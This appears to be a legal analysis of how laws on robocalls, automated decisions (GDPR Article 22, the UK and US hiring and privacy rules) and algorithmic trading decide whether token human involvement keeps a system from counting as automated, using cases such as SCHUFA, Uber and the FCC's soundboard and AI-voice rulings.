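In February 2016 a trade-group representative told FTC staff that no call center would use soundboard if the agency limited each agent to one call at a time, because the software made business sense only if it let agents handle more calls. This weakens the industry's other arguments, which were that soundboard made disclaimers accurate and gave call centers a wider choice of workers. If those benefits had been worth the cost, some call centers would presumably have used the software for single calls. The representative may have exaggerated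 to discourage a new rule, though. The software can also help a worker with a speech disability even if employers buy it for another reason.

Greisman withdrew the 2009 letter in November 2016, effective May 2017. The letter had treated the clips as a substitute for the agent's own voice, but nobody can use their own voice to hold separate conversations with several customers at once. Greisman also reasoned that a call made up of recorded clips does "deliver a prerecorded message", as the rule puts it.

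The argument about simultaneous calls would have justified a narrower rule that let agents use soundboard with one customer at a time, whereas the argument from the wording covers every soundboard call. The industry's trade association had urged the staff to punish companies that misused the software and leave the others alone. But to enforce a one-customer limit, the FTC would have had to find out how many calls each agent was handling, and if the trade-group representative was right, few call centers would have wanted to use soundboard under that limit.

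The Soundboard Association sued and lost before a trial judge. In April 2018 the D.C. Circuit dismissed the case because a staff letter was not a final agency decision, and the association could still ask the commissioners for an opinion. Judge Millett dissented. The majority did not decide whether a soundboard call is a robocall.

### A listener counts for less than a clicker

Two companies, NorthStar Alarm Services and Yodel Technologies, asked the FCC to rule that the TCPA's voice ban did not cover soundboard. The National Law Review reports that Yodel argued a "prerecorded voice message" has to be prerecorded in full, which would exclude clips that a human operator selects in real time. Manatt's *Sounding Out Stakeholders on Soundboard Technology* explains that Yodel also argued that a live agent was on the call from the start. In earlier comments on NorthStar's petition, written for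 the National Consumer Law Center, Saunders (2019) had argued that the TCPA restricts the use of a prerecorded voice, not only messages recorded in one piece.

An FCC bureau denied both petitions on December 18, 2020. According to JD Supra, the bureau found that soundboard callers "use a prerecorded voice to deliver a message" even when a live agent is present. Saunders had the better reading of the statute, because a clip is a recording and choosing when to play it doesn't make it live speech.

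The result is still odd given the same bureau's ruling on peer-to-peer texting six months earlier. Under that ruling, a person who sends each text separately can keep a platform outside the autodialer limits without deciding anything about the recipient or the message. But a soundboard worker who listens to a customer and picks every reply can't take the call outside the voice ban. Each ruling is a reasonable reading of the words the bureau had to apply, but together they can give more legal weight to clicking "send" than to listening and choosing replies.

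### "A person is not speaking them"

In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received a call in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice suggested that they skip the state's primary and "save" their votes for the general election. The following month, the FCC (2024) ruled unanimously that AI-generated voices are "artificial" under the TCPA because, as JD Supra reports its reasoning, "a person is not speaking them". Callers may still use AI voices in robocalls with consent, although the agency's news release said it had made them "illegal".

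The FCC had earlier asked about AI systems that talk with consumers as though they were live callers. It decided that the TCPA allows no exception for "technologies that purport to provide the equivalent of a live agent" (quoted by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, 2024). According to LexBlog (2024), this part of the ruling drew on the soundboard decision. Mintz (2024) says the FCC also confirmed that the ban applies even when a live agent is on the call. So if the furniture chain uses AI voices to phone its customers, it can't avoid the ban by having an employee monitor 20 conversations and step in when one goes badly.

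Greisman's reasoning from 2009 would have worked badly for these systems, because an AI agent can hold a two-way conversation without anyone controlling it. "Prerecorded" also fits them poorly, since they generate their sentences during the call. "Artificial" does fit, and it must cover something other than recordings, or Congress would not have needed the word. That makes the 2024 ruling fairly secure, even though judges have not had to follow the FCC's interpretations since *McLaughlin*.

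The ban also applies to a single call. The TCPA restricts calls that use an autodialer "or" an artificial or prerecorded voice, so a scam call to a mobile phone in a relative's cloned voice, made without consent, breaks the law even if the scammer dialed by hand. The Congressional Research Service writes instead that such a call would not legally be a robocall unless the scammer also used an autodialer. The TCPA's consent requirement also covers ordinary personal calls, such as having an AI voice phone someone about lunch.

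### Callers who need a synthetic voice

A rule this broad also covers someone who cannot speak and uses a synthetic voice to phone a friend. The FCC's *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers From Unwanted Robocalls* (August 2024) proposed to exempt calls by people with speech or hearing disabilities who use technology to communicate by phone. The proposal would not have required callers to prove a disability, because the agency saw no sign that people would abuse the exemption and thought asking for proof could invade callers' privacy.

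The statute complicates this plan because it lets the FCC exempt calls to mobile phones only if the recipient doesn't pay for them. The agency thought it unreasonable to expect disabled callers to find out whether the recipient pays for each call.

The proposed exemption also excluded advertising and telemarketing. It would have helped a person phoning a friend, but not the industry's most sympathetic example, a call-center worker with a speech disability who uses soundboard software to sell alarms. An exemption for disabled workers who handle one call at a time would protect such jobs without allowing the simultaneous calls that led the FTC to change its mind, although employers might not find the software worth buying.

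The FCC asked whether it could instead define "artificial" to exclude assistive technology. It also asked how to reconcile this with the soundboard ruling and how to keep telemarketers from using the definition as a loophole.

### A definition of an "AI-generated call"

The same proposal would have defined an "AI-generated call" as an outgoing call or text whose voice or words come from software that processes natural language, including large language models. Callers would have had to tell people, when asking for consent, that their consent might cover AI-generated calls, and to say at the start of each AI voice call that it used AI.

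The political consultants' trade association, the AAPC (2024), objected that the cost of compliance and of defending lawsuits would in effect ban AI-generated calls and texts for campaigns with little money. It also thought it unfair to penalize campaigns for using AI to do more efficiently what they could do without it, for example by cloning a candidate's voice, with the candidate's permission, for get-out-the-vote calls. Bloomberg Law's *Political Consultants Fight FCC Move to Restrict AI Robocalls* reports that AARP, which represents older Americans, supported disclosure because it could make people more alert to fraud.

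As the consultants fairly point out, a candidate's recording and a voice clone reading the same script may sound identical, but only the clone would need the extra disclosure. Both need consent when the call goes to a mobile phone. Still, one sentence at the start of a call is a small burden, and a listener has more reason to want it when the voice may belong to somebody who never said the words.

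The definition seems to remain a proposal. A May 2026 Congressional Research Service review of the FCC's work on robocalls includes the 2024 ruling on AI voices but no rule adopting the definition. The FCC itself had asked whether it needed a definition, given that the TCPA already covers artificial voices.

Adopting it would do little about text bots. The definition includes AI-written texts, but the disclosure would apply only to texts sent with an autodialer, and after *Duguid* few platforms that work from a list count as autodialers. The furniture chain could have a chatbot text its 10,000 customers and answer their replies without disclosing that it was a chatbot. The chain would need consent to hold the same conversations with an AI voice.

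The voice ban also covers only outgoing calls. The chain could text customers to invite them to call a number where an AI voice answers, and it would not need their consent to the voice.

### Political calls without consent

On August 31, 2026, Club for Growth, a conservative advocacy group, asked the FCC to let callers use artificial or recorded voices, including AI voices, for noncommercial political calls to mobile phones without consent. The group wanted to reach more voters, in more languages, before the November midterm elections. The Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026) explains that the exemption would cover political callers generally. Each caller could call a phone at most three times in 30 days and would have to offer an automated opt-out.

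Political callers may already use recorded and AI voices on landlines without consent, and Club for Growth wanted similar treatment for mobile phones. According to an Associated Press story published by ABC News, the group's president, David McIntosh, pointed out that the FCC already exempts some calls about packages, and argued that talking to a voter deserves at least as much constitutional protection as a delivery update. The landline comparison is stronger than it would have been in 1991, when mobile customers paid for each incoming call. The delivery comparison is weaker because people who get delivery updates are usually expecting a package, while these voters would not have asked for a call.

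The limit of three calls applies to each caller, so 20 groups interested in the same election could together call a voter 60 times in a month.

Anna Gomez, the only Democrat among the FCC's three active commissioners, opposed the request and predicted "a tsunami of robocalls and misinformation". Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology warned that granting it would weaken a deterrent against deceptive calls, and that voters might not know what an AI agent did with their data (Swenson, 2026, *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms*). The National Consumer Law Center also urged the FCC to refuse (Rouzer, 2026, *Stop Efforts to Greenlight AI Robocalls Ahead of the Midterms*). Some laws against deception and voter intimidation would still apply, but the TCPA lets the authorities act against a call because it lacked consent, without proving that it misled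 anyone. Two hoaxers who sent recorded calls in 2020 that falsely linked voting by mail to arrest and debt collection were fined about $5.1 million under the Act.

The Dispute Index reports that the petition was still pending on October 20, and the FCC does not appear to have ruled on it by early December.

Club for Growth said its calls would not be robocalls, but it still requested an exemption from the rule on artificial voices, so the dispute could focus on whether voters should receive such calls. In the same notice, *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Seeks Comment on Petition for Expedited Waiver* (2026), the FCC also sought comment on a texting petition that raises the older problem of whether a person's clicks keep a system from counting as automated. The petitioner, Joe Shields, asks the agency to declare that a texting platform is an autodialer if it uses "a perfunctory human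 being" only to click "send" on thousands of texts an hour. Even if the FCC agreed that such clicks should not count, a platform that works from a list would probably still fall outside the definition of an autodialer under *Duguid*.

### When a person has to do the talking

The voice ban is harder to avoid with token human involvement than the autodialer definition is, because adding a person makes no difference unless that person speaks. Clicker agents kept Hilton's calls outside the autodialer limits, but a company that uses an AI voice would not avoid the voice ban by hiring someone to start each call or approve the script.

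Requiring a person to speak also limits the number of calls, far more than requiring a click does. If the furniture chain's sales calls last three minutes, an employee who does the talking can make at most 20 an hour, while one who runs three soundboard calls at once can make 60. The trade-group representative's 2016 remark suggests that this difference matters a great deal to companies.

The ban works less well when software shapes a call in some way other than supplying the voice:

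| System | What the person does | Calls per worker at once | Does the voice ban apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soundboard | Listens and picks clips | Several | Yes |
| AI voice agent with a supervisor | Watches and can step in | Many | Yes |
| Software alters a worker's accent | Chooses the words and speaks | One | Unclear |
| AI writes the replies and a worker reads them out | Speaks | One | No |
| AI writes texts and a worker sends them | Clicks | Many | No |

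It is unclear whether the accent software counts as automated, because a person is speaking but the customer hears a computer-produced voice. The FCC's reason for calling AI voices artificial weighs against counting it, as does the limit of one call per worker. A test based strictly on the sound would count it.

A company might also have an employee say hello and then hand the call to an AI agent. In *Howard*, the Ninth Circuit looked at how a call began, so the company could argue that this one began with a human voice. That argument is doubtful because the recipient in *Howard* had to choose to play the recording, while here the company would switch voices on its own. A legislature could prevent the dispute with a law that covers an artificial voice used at any point in a call.

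Recipients may also have trouble proving what they heard. In 1991 almost anyone could recognize a recording, but a good AI voice can pass for a person. The FCC's 2024 proposal mentions a company, OriginStory, that was developing a way to mark speech as human when a device records it. Without reliable tools like this, recipients depend on the caller's records, as in the autodialer cases. Those records should at least be easier to interpret here, since a court needs to know only whether a person spoke, not what the software could have done.

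The ban doesn't cover an employee who reads an AI system's replies from a screen, even if the employer forbids changing a word. That employee may have less control over the conversation than a soundboard worker. The employee can handle only one call at a time, so the ban still limits the number of calls, but not their content. Swenson reports that Mekela Panditharatne of the Brennan Center for Justice warned that an AI system could make false promises about a candidate. A voter may be more likely to believe the same promise from a human volunteer.

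## When does a human reviewer stop a decision from counting as automated?

Laws about automated decisions depend on whether a person made the decision. That is much harder to see than whether a person spoke, which is the test under the voice ban and which a court can usually check. The best known of these laws is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's own examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without any human intervention.

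The idea is older than the TCPA. According to *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026), a French law of 1978 barred courts from judging people's behavior solely by automated processing, and an EU directive of 1995 extended the principle beyond the courts. The GDPR has applied since May 2018.

Article 22 allows solely automated decisions in three cases: when they are necessary for a contract with the person, when a law authorizes them, or when the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the company must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

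Under Article 22, the effect of human involvement depends on when it happens. An employee who takes part before the decision is made can keep the article from applying at all, while an employee's review after a complaint is a safeguard the company must provide because the decision was automated.

### The word "solely"

A literal reading of "solely" would let a company escape Article 22 by having someone click "approve". To prevent this, the EU's data protection authorities wrote in guidelines revised in February 2018 that a company cannot avoid the article by "fabricating human involvement". An employee who routinely applies automatically generated profiles, without any actual influence on the result, does not count as human involvement. A reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

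Suppose 1,000 people apply for warehouse jobs at a furniture chain. An outside vendor's software scores each application from 0 to 100 and recommends rejecting everyone below 60. A manager looks at each recommendation for five seconds and clicks to confirm it, taking about 83 minutes for all 1,000. The manager is allowed to overrule the software but never does.

Under the guidelines, these rejections are probably automated, because the manager spent five seconds on each application and nobody can read one that quickly. The manager's perfect agreement with the software is weaker evidence, since a careful reviewer might also agree with good software almost every time.

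### When a score is already a decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, found a way to deal with such cases without examining the reviewer. SCHUFA, a German company, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts, and sells them to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and erase some of it. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

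The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023) rejected that defense. Article 22 applies only to a decision that is made solely by automated processing and has a legal or similarly significant effect. The judges read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score. Software produced the score, so nobody disputed that this step was automated. The effect was significant because the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse consumers' loan applications "in almost all cases".

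The judges worried that a narrower reading could leave people without an explanation of their score. If only the bank made a decision, the GDPR's rules on automated decisions would not require SCHUFA to explain its score, and the bank could not explain it because it generally does not have the information. The CJEU also confirmed that Article 22 is a prohibition, so a company can break it even if nobody has objected to the decision.

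This approach makes producing the score, rather than granting the loan, the act that the law examines. A court therefore doesn't have to find out what, if anything, a bank employee contributed to the loan decision. No employee took part in producing the score, so the court needs to know only how much the lender relied on it, and the lender can't change that by hiring someone to confirm the result.

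The judges did not say how strong the reliance has to be. Refusal in almost all cases was enough, but it is unclear whether refusal in 70 percent of cases would be. The test also makes one company's duties depend on what another company does. If SCHUFA sells the same score to ten lenders, and nine reject everyone with a low score while the tenth reads each file carefully, SCHUFA may have made a "decision" only about the applicants to the first nine.

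The ruling could make the furniture chain's software vendor responsible for the rejections, because the manager follows the score every time. It applies less clearly if the chain built the software itself. The CJEU relied on the gap that arises when three parties are involved, but with in-house software the applicant can demand an explanation from the chain. A court would then probably have to examine what the manager did in those five seconds.

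### Two reviewers in Krakow

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal faced that kind of question in April 2023. Uber had accused four drivers of fraud and permanently closed their accounts. Its software used dozens of rules to look for signs of fraud, and employees on a risk team then reviewed the results. According to WageIndicator's *March 2021*, a summary of the trial court's ruling, two employees had to agree before Uber closed an account. The trial court had accepted this as human intervention.

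The appeal judges did not accept it for three of the four drivers. According to the law firm BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, Uber's internal protocols required employees to analyze facts beyond the software's findings. But the company did not explain how its employees had influenced these decisions, and the judges saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the three drivers or let them respond. The trade publication TaxiPoint reports that the employees worked remotely in Krakow, Poland, and that Uber had not made their qualifications clear. The judges concluded that the review was not "much more than a purely symbolic act".

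The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed that driver before closing the account. The judges thought the interview made real human involvement plausible.

An interview is useful evidence because it leaves a record and gives the reviewer facts that the software may lack. It is still only a proxy for judgment, since an employee could study a driver's trips for an hour without calling anyone, or interview the driver after the company had already decided. The ruling also rests on Uber's failure to explain itself, so it does not establish that the reviewers in Krakow did nothing.

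In *Glasser*, by contrast, one click per call was enough to keep Hilton's system from counting as automated, however little the people clicking could decide. Uber's two reviewers had much more formal power, but Uber lost because the Amsterdam judges wanted to know what the reviewers had contributed. The outcomes differ partly because the TCPA has no language about judgment, while Article 22 concerns what a decision is based on.

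On the same day, the court ruled on information requests by drivers for Uber and Ola, another ride-hailing company. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the Ola case concerned a "fraud probability score", an earnings profile and the way the company allocated rides. The judges treated the fraud score and the allocation of rides as automated decisions, eight months before the CJEU took a similar view of credit scores. They also rejected trade secrecy as a reason to withhold all explanation. In October 2023 Uber was ordered to pay €584,000 for failing to comply, according to the record of the deactivation case by Eurofound (2023), an EU agency that studies working conditions.

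A much larger penalty followed in August 2026, when the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber almost €825 million. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and concerned events between 2018 and 2022. According to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a summary from the EDPB, the board of EU data protection authorities, Uber's systems suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings. Drivers whose ratings stayed low could lose their accounts permanently.

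Uber replied that suspensions were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent deactivations, according to a news report carried by Euronext. It has appealed.

The fine is weaker guidance on token reviewers than its size suggests. The French regulator CNIL, which worked on the case, writes in *Automated decisions* (2026) that the fine rested on the "complete absence of human intervention". If that finding survives the appeal, the case will confirm that companies need a person in the process, but the 2023 ruling will remain the better guide to what that person has to do.

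### Britain's list for reviewers

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, then rewrote Article 22 in its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Since February 5, 2026, a decision has counted as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". This puts the main idea of the 2018 guidelines into the statute, so a company cannot dismiss it as a regulator's opinion.

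The Act also eased the legal restrictions a company faces if it admits that a decision is automated. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the lawyer Erskine-Fox describes a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system with safeguards. Most automated decisions are now lawful if the company tells the people affected about the decision and lets them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

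The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published draft guidance in March 2026. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point when this can affect the outcome;
- have the ability, discretion and authority to change it;
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks;
- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

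The reviewer should check the decision for every person affected. Spot checks are not enough, because the decisions that nobody checks have no human involvement. Designing the system or typing in the data does not count as human involvement. The ICO treats a bank's credit limit decisions as automated if software sets the limits and an employee looks at a case only when the customer complains.

The furniture chain's manager would fail this test, since five seconds leaves no time to consider the relevant data. Spending three minutes on each application would take 50 hours instead of 83 minutes. The chain could pay for those hours, or accept that its decisions are automated and provide the safeguards. It could also keep the five-second reviews and call them meaningful, which would cost the least if nobody checked.

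In *Unequal Uncertainty*, Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) warn that the Act encourages this third choice, because a company that puts a person in the process may avoid the safeguards altogether. They add that the reviewer can introduce their own biases. The incentive is probably weaker than under the EU's rule, where admitting that a decision is automated can make it unlawful. But a company can still save money by adding a nominal reviewer, who costs very little, instead of explaining decisions and handling challenges.

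The examples in the ICO's draft also leave it unclear when a system is making a decision and when it is only applying a person's rule. The ICO does not treat a system as making a decision if it merely applies a simple rule that a person has already set, such as which payment cards a shop accepts. In another example, an employer's clocking-in system flags a worker who has been late a set number of times, and a manager reviews the data before issuing a warning. The ICO considers this meaningful human involvement. If the employer removed the manager and sent the warning automatically, it could argue that the system was only applying a human rule about lateness and so made no automated decision. The ICO might well reject that argument for something as serious as a warning.

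Consultation on the draft ended on May 29, 2026, according to the law firm Freeths' *ICO consults on updated automated decision making and profiling guidance*. The Act lets ministers specify what counts as meaningful involvement, so the regulator's interpretation may not be final.

Some employers appear not to meet the standard. According to the law firm A&O Shearman, the ICO spoke to more than 30 employers about recruitment software and found that they often relied solely on the tools, without effective human oversight. A group of that size cannot show how common the problem is, but these employers were dealing with the regulator, and companies that avoid it are unlikely to be more careful.

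### Being needed and being able to correct

A reviewer can be necessary to a decision without having much power over it. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes necessity from power. A reviewer has a constitutive role if the process cannot produce a decision without them, and a corrective role if the process runs by default but they can stop it or change the result.

The furniture chain could set up its software either way. In the constitutive version, the software waits for the manager to confirm each rejection. In the corrective version, it sends all the rejections at 5 p.m. unless the manager objects. If the manager goes home sick, the first version rejects nobody and the second rejects everyone below 60. On a normal day, when the manager agrees with every rejection, applicants get the same letters under both versions.

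Each of Hilton's calls required a person to click, but that didn't mean the clicker could prevent a bad call. The clickers apparently had almost no power to do so.

Baum and Laux argue that Article 22 is naturally read as requiring a person in a constitutive role, so someone who approves everything can satisfy its wording. They think a well-prepared supervisor in a corrective role may protect people better, and find that idea in Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which requires effective oversight of high-risk systems. They also see a conflict of interest when one person has both the constitutive and corrective roles. The chain's manager has to clear 1,000 applications to keep hiring on schedule, and stopping to question any of them delays the work.

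Their criticism fits the wording of Article 22 better than the way regulators and judges have applied it. The 2018 guidelines call for a reviewer with a real ability to change the outcome, and the Amsterdam court looked for the same. In practice, a decision falls outside the article only if a reviewer examines each case and has the authority to change the result. The British draft states both requirements explicitly.

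Requiring both can discourage a sensible design. Suppose the chain's best recruiter spends half an hour on each of the 20 applications closest to the cutoff and leaves the other 980 to the software. That might correct more mistakes than spending five seconds on each of the 1,000, but 980 decisions would have no reviewer. This is not a serious problem under the British rules, because the chain can treat those 980 as automated and provide the safeguards. The chain would need one of the three exceptions for them under the EU's rule, which gives a company more reason to have its reviewers look briefly at every application.

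The distinction also depends on where one decision ends and another begins, as Baum and Laux acknowledge. A bank employee may be needed to grant a loan but has no part in calculating the credit score. The CJEU reached its result in SCHUFA by examining the score.

### How three American laws word the test

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 covers a hiring or promotion tool if the employer uses its score, classification or recommendation to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". An employer that uses such an "automated employment decision tool" must notify candidates, commission an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary of the audit. The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones.

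The ordinary meaning of "substantially assist" would cover a tool whose score a manager considers carefully before deciding. In 2023 the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the city agency that enforces the law, adopted a rule that narrowed the phrase. Under the rule, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways, including by people.

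An employer is therefore covered if it gives a software score 40 percent of the weight in its decision and an interview and references 30 percent each. It is no longer covered if it changes the weights to 33 percent for the score, 34 percent for the interview and 33 percent for references, though few candidates would notice the difference. Many managers do not use numerical weights, so the employer has to decide afterwards which factor mattered most, and it has an incentive to name the interview to avoid being covered.

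California's privacy regulations apply to technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decisionmaking. Technology substantially replaces human decisionmaking when a business uses its output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyze it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision. The state approved the regulations in September 2025, and the duties for such technology begin on January 1, 2027, as Rijo notes.

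An earlier draft of California's regulations would also have covered technology whose output was "a key factor" in a person's decision, but the final version dropped this. The change excluded technology used by a manager who reads every application carefully but gives great weight to the technology's score.

Colorado's 2024 AI law focused on the system's contribution to a decision rather than the reviewer's. It covered systems that made important decisions, such as those about jobs or loans, or were a "substantial factor" in making them. An AI system's output was a substantial factor if it assisted in making the decision and could alter the outcome. Adding a reviewer, even a careful one, would have done little to take a system outside the law, because its output could still assist the reviewer and alter the outcome.

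That law never took effect. Colorado postponed it to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026. The new law starts in January 2027 and applies to technology that materially influences a decision. It still focuses on the technology, but companies will have to judge what "materially" means, much as they would have had to judge "substantial" in the federal robocall bills.

The table shows how much these tests differ by comparing the furniture chain's five-second manager with a careful one. The careful manager reads each application and sometimes disagrees with the software, but still gives its score more weight than anything else.

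| Test | Five-second manager | Careful manager |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, under the 2018 guidelines | Probably automated | Not automated |
| GDPR, under *SCHUFA* | The vendor's score is probably a decision | Depends on how strongly the manager relies on the score |
| UK Act, under the draft guidance | Automated | Not automated |
| New York City rule | Covered | Covered |
| California regulations | Covered | Not covered |
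| Colorado's 2024 wording | Covered | Covered |

On paper, all six tests cover the five-second manager. They differ on the careful manager because the laws have different purposes. A careful reviewer achieves the aim of a law meant to ensure that a person considers each case. New York's law, however, is meant to find out whether the software is biased, and the audit is still useful because even a careful reviewer can trust a biased score.

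### What happened in New York

These results depend on someone knowing what the manager did. In New York, usually only the employer knows, and it decides for itself whether the law applies.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the documents that Local Law 144 requires. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. At least 373 of the employers (95 percent) had apparently published no audit.

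Some of the 95 percent may have obeyed the law. Some may not have used such software, and others may have posted an audit where the students did not find it. Others may have used the software but decided, some perhaps correctly, that it did not outweigh their other criteria. Still others may have ignored the law. The researchers coined the term "null compliance" because nobody outside a company can tell which of these happened.

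In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published a review of the city's enforcement. The city agency had looked at 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The auditors could not confirm these as violations because they could not determine from the outside how each employer used its software. Still, the gap suggests that the agency's checks were not very thorough.

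### Why self-assessment hides evasion

A company that decides its reviewer's involvement is meaningful usually has no further duties under the rules on automated decisions. It doesn't have to publish an audit in New York or offer the British safeguards. The people affected then receive no notice that software was involved, so they have little reason to complain, and a regulator that waits for complaints is unlikely to investigate.

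This is less of a problem under the TCPA. People who receive unwanted texts can count them and sue, even if they do not know what equipment the sender used. A rejected job applicant, however, cannot tell from a short email whether a manager spent five seconds or half an hour on the application.

Rights to information do not fully solve this, because they often depend on the same threshold. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision, but the Amsterdam court read that right as covering only solely automated decisions. Sargeant and colleagues explain that in the UK the right is now limited to decisions subject to the Act's safeguards. A company that wrongly calls its decisions human can therefore also withhold the explanation that might expose the mistake.

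The GDPR helps people who challenge a decision by requiring companies to be able to demonstrate that they follow its principles. Uber lost the 2023 appeal largely because it could not show what its reviewers had done. But this requirement helps only once someone brings a case. The Uber drivers knew that they had lost their accounts and had organizations to help them, yet the French complaint, which dates from 2020, took six years to lead to the fine on automated decisions.

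Records would make self-assessment easier to check. The ICO tells companies to keep a record of how a person took part in each decision. Sargeant and colleagues propose that companies also log whether the reviewer agreed with the software and why. They think this is probably the strongest safeguard against rubber-stamping. Timestamps alone would expose the furniture chain's manager. But records help only if the duty to keep them also applies to companies that consider their decisions human. Local Law 144 places no such duty on an employer that has concluded the law doesn't cover its software.

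## How do rules for trading and driving draw the same line?

European trading law can classify a system without investigating how carefully a person reviewed its work. MiFID II, the EU's main law on financial markets, imposes extra duties on firms that engage in "algorithmic trading". Article 4(1)(39) defines this as trading in which a computer algorithm automatically determines "individual parameters of orders" with "limited or no human intervention". The parameters include whether to place an order, its timing, price and quantity, and how to manage it afterwards. The definition excludes systems used only to send orders to a trading venue, confirm them or process completed trades, according to the glossary entry *algorithmic trading* from the FCA, the UK's financial regulator.

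Article 18 of Delegated Regulation 2017/565, which fills in the details of MiFID II, defines "limited" human intervention, a term that could otherwise have caused the same trouble as "human intervention" did under the TCPA. Human intervention counts as limited or absent if software, following parameters set in advance, makes any decision "at any of the stages" of starting, generating, routing or executing an order. Britain kept this wording after leaving the EU, as Better Regulation's *Article 18 Algorithmic trading* shows.

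### A trader who clicks "approve"

Suppose an algorithm proposes buying 500 shares of a company at €20 each, and the order goes out only if a trader clicks "approve". This is still algorithmic trading, because the algorithm chose the quantity and price.

The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national regulators, notes in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (February 2026) that some firms require a trader to authorize orders, one at a time or in batches. These firms may argue that they therefore fall outside the definition of algorithmic trading. ESMA rejects this argument because an algorithm still determined parameters of the order, even if a trader approved it. In its view, human intervention takes trading outside the definition only when people determine all the parameters.

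Under a rule like this, Hilton's clicker agents would have made no difference, because software had already selected the customer. A court would not have needed to find out whether an agent could skip a name.

ESMA's reading gives the word "limited" almost no effect. Under it, a trader who studies each proposal for ten minutes and rejects half of them is still sending algorithmic orders, just like a trader who approves everything. A firm could argue in court that the directive meant to exempt the first trader, who intervenes a great deal. That argument remains open because ESMA (2026) describes the briefing as non-binding, but Article 18 is binding and makes the argument hard to win.

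Treating the two traders alike makes more sense given that the law is meant to prevent market disruption. A faulty algorithm can send disruptive orders before a careful trader notices the fault. Covering some harmless systems also does less damage than under the TCPA, where being covered can mean paying $500 per message. A covered trading firm may keep trading, but it has to test its algorithms, control the orders they produce and show that its systems can handle twice the peak volume of the previous six months.

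### Alerts, slices and retyped orders

Software can help a trader without making the trading algorithmic. ESMA's *Algorithmic trading* (2017) says that using an algorithm only to alert a trader to an investment opportunity does not count as algorithmic trading, as long as no algorithm then executes the order.

A trade can also count as algorithmic because of what software does after a person has made the investment decision. According to ESMA's *Direct Electronic Access (DEA) and algorithmic trading* (2022), this happens when a trader decides to buy 100,000 shares and a program splits the order into small pieces. A program that only picks the trading venue and passes the order on unchanged does not make the trade algorithmic. Article 18 lists "routing" among its stages, but the directive itself excludes pure routing, so ESMA includes routing only when the router changes something about the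 order besides the venue.

Copying an algorithm's suggestion by hand is harder to classify than receiving an alert or clicking an approval button. Suppose the algorithm displays "buy 500 at €20" and the trader types exactly that into a separate program. The trader may not have determined any of the parameters, despite entering them all. ESMA's exemption for alerts seems to help the firm, because the algorithm only informed someone. Its 2026 briefing suggests the opposite, because the test there is who determined the parameters. A firm could exploit this uncertainty by paying people to copy orders, much as Hilton paid people to click, but copying takes seconds, and many trading strategies would be unprofitable with that delay.

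Firms might also try dividing the work between them, but ESMA's briefing says that a firm executing an order generated by another firm's algorithm is engaged in algorithmic trading. *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, an analysis by the law firm CMS, says it is unclear how this would work in practice, or whether ESMA meant to cover only outsourcing.

### Regulation AT and its typing exemption

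In December 2015, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, proposed a similar definition in *Regulation Automated Trading* (Regulation AT). Trading would count as algorithmic if a computer made any determination about an order, including which venue to send it to. The CFTC included automated order routers because they too can cause harm. It cited Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost more than $460 million after errors in coding and testing its router.

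The only exemption based on human involvement was for orders "whose every parameter or attribute is manually entered" by a person, with no further discretion by a computer. The CFTC said more limited intervention would not be enough, because the risks remained when a person took part only at particular stages. An algorithm's order would therefore not have been exempt just because a person clicked to approve it.

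Typing an order by hand would have exempted it from the CFTC's proposed rule, even if an algorithm had generated it. The CFTC noticed this and asked the public whether the rule should cover such orders. It reasoned that people who type orders can also disrupt markets. That is true, but it is an argument for regulating all orders, whether or not an algorithm suggested them.

The proposal's reach caused more trouble than its treatment of human intervention. The CFTC had estimated that it would cover 420 firms, while some commenters expected thousands. The CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading* (2016), a revised proposal, kept the definition of algorithmic trading but applied the main duties only to firms that traded at least 20,000 contracts a day on average, which would have left about 120 firms. The CFTC added a clause to prevent firms from spreading their trades among several companies to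 stay below the threshold. It also proposed basic risk controls for all electronic trading, so the smaller firms' orders would still have passed through some checks.

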